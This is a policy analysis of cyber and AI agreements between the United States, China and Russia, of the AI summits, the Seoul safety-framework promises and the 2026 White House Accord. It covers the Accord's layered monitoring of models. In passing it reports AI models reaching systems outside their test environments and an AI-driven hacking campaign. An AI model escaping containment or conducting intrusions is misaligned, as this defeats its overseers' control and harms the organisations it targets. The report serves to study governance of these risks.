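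The link through the nuclear centres remained after the working group ended. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the coming presidential election. The message got through, but its effect is unclear. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count, and they could not tell whether Russia had ever planned any. Emails that Russian hackers had stolen continued to appear until the election.

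Joe Biden tried something closer to Obama's approach to Xi. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, which the FBI linked to a criminal group called DarkSide, shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Biden said the Russian government had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory, though he did not accuse it of the attack. When he met Putin in Geneva on 16 June, he gave him a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. They agreed only that experts would discuss the matter.

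On 2 July another group, REvil, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by the American company Kaseya. Biden called Putin a week later, and REvil's websites disappeared within days, though nobody explained why. In September the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said there was still no indication that Russia had acted against ransomware gangs. On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses at American request and detained 14 suspected members of REvil. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the pipeline attack.

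Russian troops were already massing around Ukraine, and some observers took the arrests as a hint of what Washington would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded on 24 February. In April a Russian official said the United States had left the talks and closed the channel. Russian courts sentenced some of the men, but mainly for offences involving stolen bank cards. In 2025 four of them were released because they had already served their time.

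| | Obama and Putin, 2013 | Obama and Xi, 2015 | Biden and Putin, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Two years of official talks | Envoy talks under threat of sanctions | A list that Biden brought with him |
| What the leaders agreed | Three communication links and a working group | No commercial theft; a dialogue and a hotline | Expert talks |
| Visible result | One link carried a warning in 2016 | Fewer detected intrusions, a fall that began in 2014 | Fourteen arrests |
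| What became of the talks | Suspended after Crimea | No regular meetings after 2017 | Ended after the invasion of Ukraine |

The 2021 talks produced the most concrete result, although they had the loosest basis. Outsiders could see that the arrests had happened, whereas they could only infer that China was holding back. But the arrests also suggest that Moscow could have acted against the gang much sooner, and it had no reason to continue once relations collapsed.

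### The same dispute in 2026

Xi did not renounce the kind of Chinese operations that now most worry American officials. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* (2026) describes two such operations. Hackers known as Volt Typhoon have infiltrated American energy, water and communications networks, which they could disrupt in a future conflict. The Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies may have exposed nearly every American's phone data.

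Neither Salt Typhoon nor Volt Typhoon clearly breaks the 2015 agreement. Salt Typhoon looks like traditional espionage, which the agreement does not prohibit. Volt Typhoon would violate a ban on targeting infrastructure, but the published text contains no such ban. China could therefore comply fully with the agreement while the threat to the United States grew.

The agreement's wording has aged well in that it prohibits theft for commercial advantage without specifying a technique, so it applies equally to theft carried out by AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous spying campaign by hackers linked to China, aimed at about 30 organisations. The agreement would cover that campaign if the Chinese government had supported it and the aim was commercial advantage, but those are the two hardest facts to establish.

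American leverage has weakened as well. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the trade deal they had reached with China that autumn. Ten years earlier, it was China that had made concessions, to protect a summit. The government that most wants relations to look good gives way, and frequent summits can make the host as vulnerable as the visitor.

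Trump said after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had replied by talking about American attacks on China. "You know, what they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. CSIS considers this a notable concession because it seems to equate the two countries' behaviour. The two are probably equivalent in spying generally. But the 2015 agreement depended on the claim that some kinds of hacking are worse than others, and a president who drops that claim will find it harder to object when China engages in those kinds.

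### When a breach is secret

The earlier example assumed that the victim always notices a breach, which may not hold when breaches can be kept secret. Under that assumption, a deal that brings each side 1 per period but lets a side that cheats take 3 at once lasts only if the discount factor is at least 2/3.

Suppose instead that the victim detects a breach, and traces it to the right government, with probability *p*. Suppose also that it wrongly blames an honest partner with probability *f* in any period. Cooperation ends after any accusation, right or wrong. The discount factor must then be at least

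2 / (2 + p − 3f)

If the victim catches half of all breaches and never makes a false accusation, the patience required rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If it also blames an honest partner one time in ten, the requirement rises to 0.91. If it does so one time in six, no amount of patience is enough, because a government that expects to be blamed anyway has little reason to comply.

In this example, each false accusation does as much harm as three missed breaches. That is a reason to be cautious about attribution and to show the other side some evidence. Governments find it difficult to share evidence. The law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, an analysis of the 2015 deal, pointed out that Washington might not want to document its proof because doing so could compromise intelligence. China can then deny everything, and other countries have to decide whom to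 believe. A collision between two warships is easier to establish because both captains know that it happened.

Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by promising actions that both sides can observe. For example, both sides can tell whether a government answered a request within an agreed time, even if they never agree on who did the hacking. The 2015 dialogue was set up to review whether governments answered on time, and the same approach could suit the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026. Each government would notice if the other stopped answering, although prompt answers would not prove that the theft had stopped.

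## AI summits and the promises made at them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a document by the next summit, in Paris. Such a promise is much easier to check than a promise not to steal secrets, and the companies' response is the most direct evidence available on how a deadline works in AI policy. Governments at these summits mostly signed declarations, and the subject changed with each host.

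### Who signed and who refused

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. A few heads of government attended, but ministers and company executives did most of the talking, so it was only partly a leader summit. It might have been the last of its kind, as *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* pointed out. By 2025, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, was describing the summits as a structured, recurring process in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

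| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major participant |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China, which also did not sign a wider statement by ministers |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
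| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

At Bletchley the signatories agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together. At the Paris summit, the French hosts widened the subject to investment, jobs and the environment. Britain complained that the Paris text was unclear about how governance would work in practice and dealt too little with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there against heavy regulation.

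The United States signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government rejected global governance of AI. The New Delhi declaration has the most signatures of any from the AI summits and required very little of its signatories, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

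### What outlived the meetings

The Bletchley participants also agreed to create AI safety institutes, test AI products before release and set up an expert panel to report on the state of the technology. All three survive in some form.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and both have since dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Donald Trump's administration cancelled much of Joe Biden's AI policy but kept the American institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the center's predecessor under Biden.

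At Seoul, ten countries and the EU announced they would link such institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members, which do not include China, have run joint tests of AI models.

The expert panel's work became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His team published an interim version for Seoul, a full report shortly before Paris and a second one shortly before New Delhi. The summits gave the writers fixed deadlines, which they met even after the hosts had lost interest in AI safety.

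The report is the clearest product of the summits, because governments commissioned it at Bletchley. It is harder to credit the summits with the institutes. Britain's institute grew out of an existing taskforce on advanced AI, and Biden had signed an order on AI safety two days before the Bletchley meeting began. Both governments might have built something similar without the summit, which may have affected little more than the date of the announcement. Still, unlike a declaration, the institutes have staff and regular work, as does the naval commission that reviews incidents at sea.

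### The Seoul deadline

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's own policy for finding dangerous capabilities in its models and responding to them. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that each framework would have to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

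Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* lists the sixteen original signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that four more joined later, bringing the total to 20.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024 and another thirteen that had signed at Seoul but did not yet have one, so three of the sixteen Seoul signatories already had a framework.

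| Date | Position of the signatories |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3 of the original 16 had a framework |
| 10 February 2025, the deadline | 6 of the 16 had fully met the commitments, 4 had partly met them and 6 had fallen short |
| Late 2025 | 12 of 20 had a framework, including 10 of the original 16 |

The deadline figures come from a tracker run by a watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), which named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise. In the later count, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing, among them all three Chinese firms, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

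These counts show a strong deadline effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first ten days of February, and then the publishing stopped. The twelve companies with frameworks in late 2025 included Magic and Nvidia, which had joined after Seoul. That leaves ten of the original sixteen, the same number the tracker had counted as fully or partly compliant on the day of the deadline. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) still had no framework nine months later.

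Missing the deadline had no formal consequence, and by then the Paris summit had turned to other topics. Companies that intended to publish had a reason to do so that week, but the rest faced only a little embarrassment, which did not grow with further delay. The deadline probably affected when companies published more than whether they did. Still, it is hard to believe that seven of the sixteen would have produced a framework within five months without a deadline.

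xAI met the deadline with a draft and gave itself another three months to finish. It missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025.

### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that bound it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked for this by scoring all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

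The benchmark is severe, since those industries have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison is with the companies' own best practice. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt arrangements that banks have used for years, and narrowest in risk analysis, where some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

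The frameworks were weakest on the parts closest to the central promise at Seoul. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The frameworks relied mainly on words like "severe" and "acceptable". Most also left a pause in development to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider", and gave the final decision to its executives. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

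Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so their scores may not reflect how careful a company is. A careful company may write a document with little detail. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that firms with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because these firms are less likely to have to act on them.

### Frameworks that changed

The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed if they published their reasons. Three of the leading developers have since weakened their frameworks in at least some respects.

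- xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI may show such experts fuller versions of its publications. An earlier promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it "may" do so.
- Google DeepMind's second framework set one threshold at AI that could, for example, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The third removed the number. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.
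- Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, a change it made in early 2026.

Anthropic published long explanations, so it followed the letter of the Seoul text's procedure for changing its framework. But the promise it dropped was more central to what the companies had agreed. The other two companies made smaller changes, for which Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification.

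Like Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic measure themselves against their rivals. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, and Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Each clause is reasonable for a firm that fears losing business to a less careful one. But if several companies have such clauses, once one lowers its standards, the others are allowed to do the same. The threat of retaliation does not deter the first company, because it loses nothing when its rivals follow and may even welcome it.

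The frameworks have survived partly because laws now require some of what companies had promised voluntarily. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. These fines could also encourage companies to write vaguer rules. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI also requires its signatories to supply a framework.

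### Scoring the 2023 White House promises

The Seoul commitments had a forerunner in the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These covered matters such as safety testing, protection against theft and labels for AI-generated content, but included no deadline or monitoring. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess whether the companies had kept them.

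They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a direct excerpt from the text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. A 1 required public evidence from the company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

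The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, got 13. Companies received full marks for labelling audio and images even if they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators on labelling, the average falls to about 47 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, and eleven companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the first figure matches its breakdown by company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the American institute.

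A zero in this study means that a company showed no evidence of compliance, and most of the commitments did not require it to show any. Firms have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their models, but each indicator on that subject was publicly met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months before they were scored. They think the promises already suited the first group's business better, which is the selection problem again. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but a firm that wants customers would do that anyway.

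The commitments have survived because nobody formally withdrew them when Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. Compliance is patchy, and the scores cannot measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. The study's main advice to governments is to make such promises more specific and to have companies report within, say, six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

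### Red lines by the end of 2026

Two further efforts have dates that are now close. The first is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the civil society groups French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners.

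The organisers do not insist on a particular list, but their examples include AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons, systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission, and systems that nobody can switch off.

This deadline is unusual because the people who set it would not have to meet it, and no government has to explain itself on 1 January if the deadline is missed. The organisers hoped to use the pressure of dates that did bind governments, so they suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit and a fuller list at UN talks in Geneva in July 2026.

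The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries in its first six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, including loss of human control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. These discussions are not an agreement between governments, and neither is the dialogue that Trump and Xi Jinping announced in September 2026, which does not prohibit anything.

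The full request will almost certainly fail, given how long the chemical weapons talks took. The organisers' more modest goal for the end of 2026 is either a UN resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by ministers from willing countries that starts treaty talks. Either would technically meet the deadline.

A much better measure of success than the number of supporters would be whether the text prohibits a specific act, designates who will check compliance and includes both the United States and China. The organisers cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, in which 193 countries called for an end to using AI for mass surveillance, but several of those countries still use it that way.

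### The White House Accord

The second effort involves far fewer parties. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. All of the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that the idea for the accord came out of a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the speaker of the House at the state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and the executives agreed the one-page text over lunch at the White House. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign.

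*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the Accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text set no legal duties, penalties or dates, though Trump called it morally binding.

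A government task force took over the follow-up in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told the companies to disclose incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the missing dates with them, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The right-hand column below suggests what an outsider should look for.

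| Date | What each company has agreed to do | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor and says what it may inspect |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap contains dates and tests that a model could fail |
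| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | The committee reports what it found |

The last promise is the weakest. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company will see it.

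These deadlines are artificial, but the companies will probably meet most of them. Only six firms are involved, each accepted the dates four weeks before the first deadline, and a company can hire an auditor without changing its models. The Seoul frameworks suggest that problems will arise later, over what the auditors may see and what happens when they object.

This time there is a baseline for measuring change. Before the Accord, seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, and OpenAI was the only one of the six signatories to score above 25 per cent for a board committee on risk. It would be a visible change if the other five set up such a committee by February. If xAI took on an outside auditor, that would partly reverse its retreat of August 2025.

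Even then, the Accord may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed in the preceding months that their models had reached systems outside the test environments, so they had reasons of their own to tighten control. The most convincing evidence of the Accord's effect would be a case where a company held back a model it wanted to sell because an auditor objected.

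## US-China talks on AI since 2023

The six American companies have promises due by the end of December. The American and Chinese governments set a date of 30 November for the next meeting of the AI dialogue they established in September. As of 5 December, there was no public record that they had kept to that date. Earlier AI promises between the two countries have also lapsed without any announcement.

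| Meeting | What the two sides promised on AI | Date for the next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Talks between officials on the risks of advanced AI | None | Officials met in Geneva six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | None | They later agreed to a second round, which never took place |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Neither government has withdrawn the promise |
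| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between the two governments | None | Officials met in New York four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | November | No public record of the next exchange |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions | None | The leaders expect to meet again in December |

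### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during an Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. They agreed only that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI, although earlier press reports had suggested that they would restrict AI in drones and nuclear command.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete outcome and described the day as "setting up the table". When Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing that August, the two governments agreed to hold a second round, again without setting a date.

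Nobody has fully explained why the second round of talks never took place. Biden left office five months after the August agreement, and in 2025 the two countries fought a tariff war. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to a practical obstacle, which is that neither government has a single body with the skill to test AI models, authority over national security and access to the top leaders. That may explain why talks achieve little, but it explains their absence less well, since the two governments were no better organised when they met in Geneva. The likelier causes seem to be the change of president and the lack of a set date for the second round, which left the new administration with no scheduled meeting to keep or cancel.

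Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the American election, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with a later agreement. This is most likely the Lima agreement, in which case the Geneva meeting had some use even though it seemed to achieve nothing at the time.

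The Lima promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons has survived, but neither side can check whether the other is complying. Its effect is probably small because neither Washington nor Beijing was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The public commitment was new for China, but the United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022.

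### How the September agreement came about

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. The leaders also arranged for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The AI talks had no set date and began only in the week of Xi's visit.

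Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. He then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that both sides had agreed to an incident line. He expected senior officials to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

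Bessent announced the agreement on a channel three days before Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The leaders approved what their officials had negotiated, and nobody has identified an AI question that they settled themselves. But Xi's visit served as a deadline. After four months without a meeting on AI, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel within a few days.

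When they met, Xi and Trump seem to have disagreed about how much to do about AI. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

### Three versions of one date

The two governments then described the result in separate texts. The White House gave the date of the next exchange as "by" November 2026, while the Chinese list of outcomes, which Xinhua published, gave it as "in" November. China's Commerce Ministry (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, an official's explanation of the trade talks, gave it as before the end of November, which is closer to the American wording. Since the two Chinese texts also differ from each other, the gap between Washington and Beijing probably came from drafting rather than from a real disagreement. Under all three versions, the deadline had passed by 1 December.

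CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. Although the name matters little, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other agreed to.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Officials apparently meant to settle this in November. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the specific problems would have to wait for the next round, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked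 to China's state broadcaster. It listed what the two sides still had to decide:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model is a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

Without answers to these questions, a government cannot break its promise to use the channel, because nobody has decided when it must use it.

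Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva talks, but the new dialogue is part of the trade negotiations led by Bessent and He. China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York session as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, and their teams have held eight rounds of trade talks since 2025, so the two sides no longer need a special occasion to discuss AI. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips can now interrupt the dialogue more easily, and neither man is responsible for testing AI models or for military warnings.

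### No record of the November exchange

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke with He by video on 6 November. They discussed how to carry out what the leaders had agreed, and China expressed serious concern about recent American economic restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI. Four days later, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

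The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month. The caption is weak evidence, because an editor may have copied the September wording.

Probably no formal exchange on AI took place in November. In September, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first session the day after the talks ended. Both governments had reason to publicise a second one, and Bessent was giving interviews about the trip by 20 November. Officials may still have discussed AI in Shenzhen and decided to say nothing, or to count that conversation as the promised exchange.

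The trade promises from the same week make a useful comparison, because the same two officials were responsible for them.

| Promise of September 2026 | Date given | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade, a body to manage tariff cuts | None | First met by video on 13 November |
| Working group on farm trade | First meeting by the end of 2026 | Meeting planned |
| Lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each way | None | Not final |
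| Next exchange of the AI dialogue | November | No public record |
| AI incident channel | None | No public sign of staff or procedures |

The Board of Trade had no deadline but met within eight weeks, based on the Chinese Commerce Ministry's date for its first meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Its members had specific goods to discuss, and farmers and exporters in both countries were waiting for the result. The AI dialogue had a firmer date but no comparable group pressing for it to meet. Trade officials may also have had an easier subject. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was simple to advance compared with AI and chips.

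The channel has made no more visible progress. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was working about ten weeks after diplomats signed the agreement for it in 1963. By 5 December 2026, ten weeks had also passed since the Washington summit. The comparison slightly favours the hotline, because the 1963 agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, while Trump and Xi had agreed only to have a channel.

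### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on the same day as their nuclear declaration with Vladimir Putin. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

China's account doesn't confirm an agreement on AI guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication about AI's risks and keep AI under human control. It does report that the two sides agreed on an action plan for relations in general, so Xinhua distinguished agreements from one leader's proposals. As of early December, no known White House text confirmed the guardrails either.

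The American claim is narrower and comes from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He explained that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

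A rule requiring humans to take part in any military decision involving AI would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically. A rule limited to major actions would allow that, and would forbid only something like an attack that no person had approved. Either would go further than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

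The written record is weaker than it was after Lima in 2024, when both governments published the same promise. In 2026 the American version comes from a cabinet member's television interview, and Xi's published remarks concern AI in general and do not mention weapons. The leaders had a document on nuclear risks to sign that day, but it did not repeat the Lima promise. They probably agreed in conversation that humans should stay in charge, since Xi had said much the same in public. But a later American government that accused China of breaking that agreement would have no text to cite.

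Ng reports that Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Chips, global rules and the Miami meeting

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad that could legally buy the chips. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence for chips that will go to data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day the leaders met.

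In 2015 the Obama administration held back sanctions over hacking to protect Xi's visit, and in December 2025 the Trump administration paused sanctions to protect a trade deal. This time Washington imposed its restrictions before the summit, and Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. An approaching summit therefore does not always stop a government from acting.

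There is no evidence that China cancelled the AI exchange in protest at the chip rule, and by 16 November half the month had already gone. Still, the rule makes it harder to keep up the separation that officials had managed in New York. Washington tries to slow Chinese AI mainly by restricting chips, and Chinese officials had already complained about such restrictions in Geneva. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military pledge. In the same interview he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

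The governments also disagree about where talks should lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules. Its foreign ministry described talks with the United States as one path alongside the UN, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

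This disagreement limits how far the dialogue can expand more than it threatens the channel itself. Two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on who should write the rules for other countries. The disagreement would matter more if Beijing used the dialogue to build support for a UN process, or if Washington refused to put any definition of an incident in writing because it looked like a rule.

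Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, and neither government has announced an AI session. The truce dates from October 2025, when China also agreed to lift controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. China's Commerce Ministry hopes to arrange a further extension through senior trade talks before the end of the year.

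The truce date is artificial, but if the two sides let it pass, the tariffs and other measures they have suspended could return. Missing the AI date had no such consequence, which may be why officials let it slip. In Miami they will have about four weeks left to save the truce, so trade could easily crowd out AI. The AI talks could also benefit if both leaders want something friendly to announce alongside a difficult trade decision.

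### The Phase One purchases

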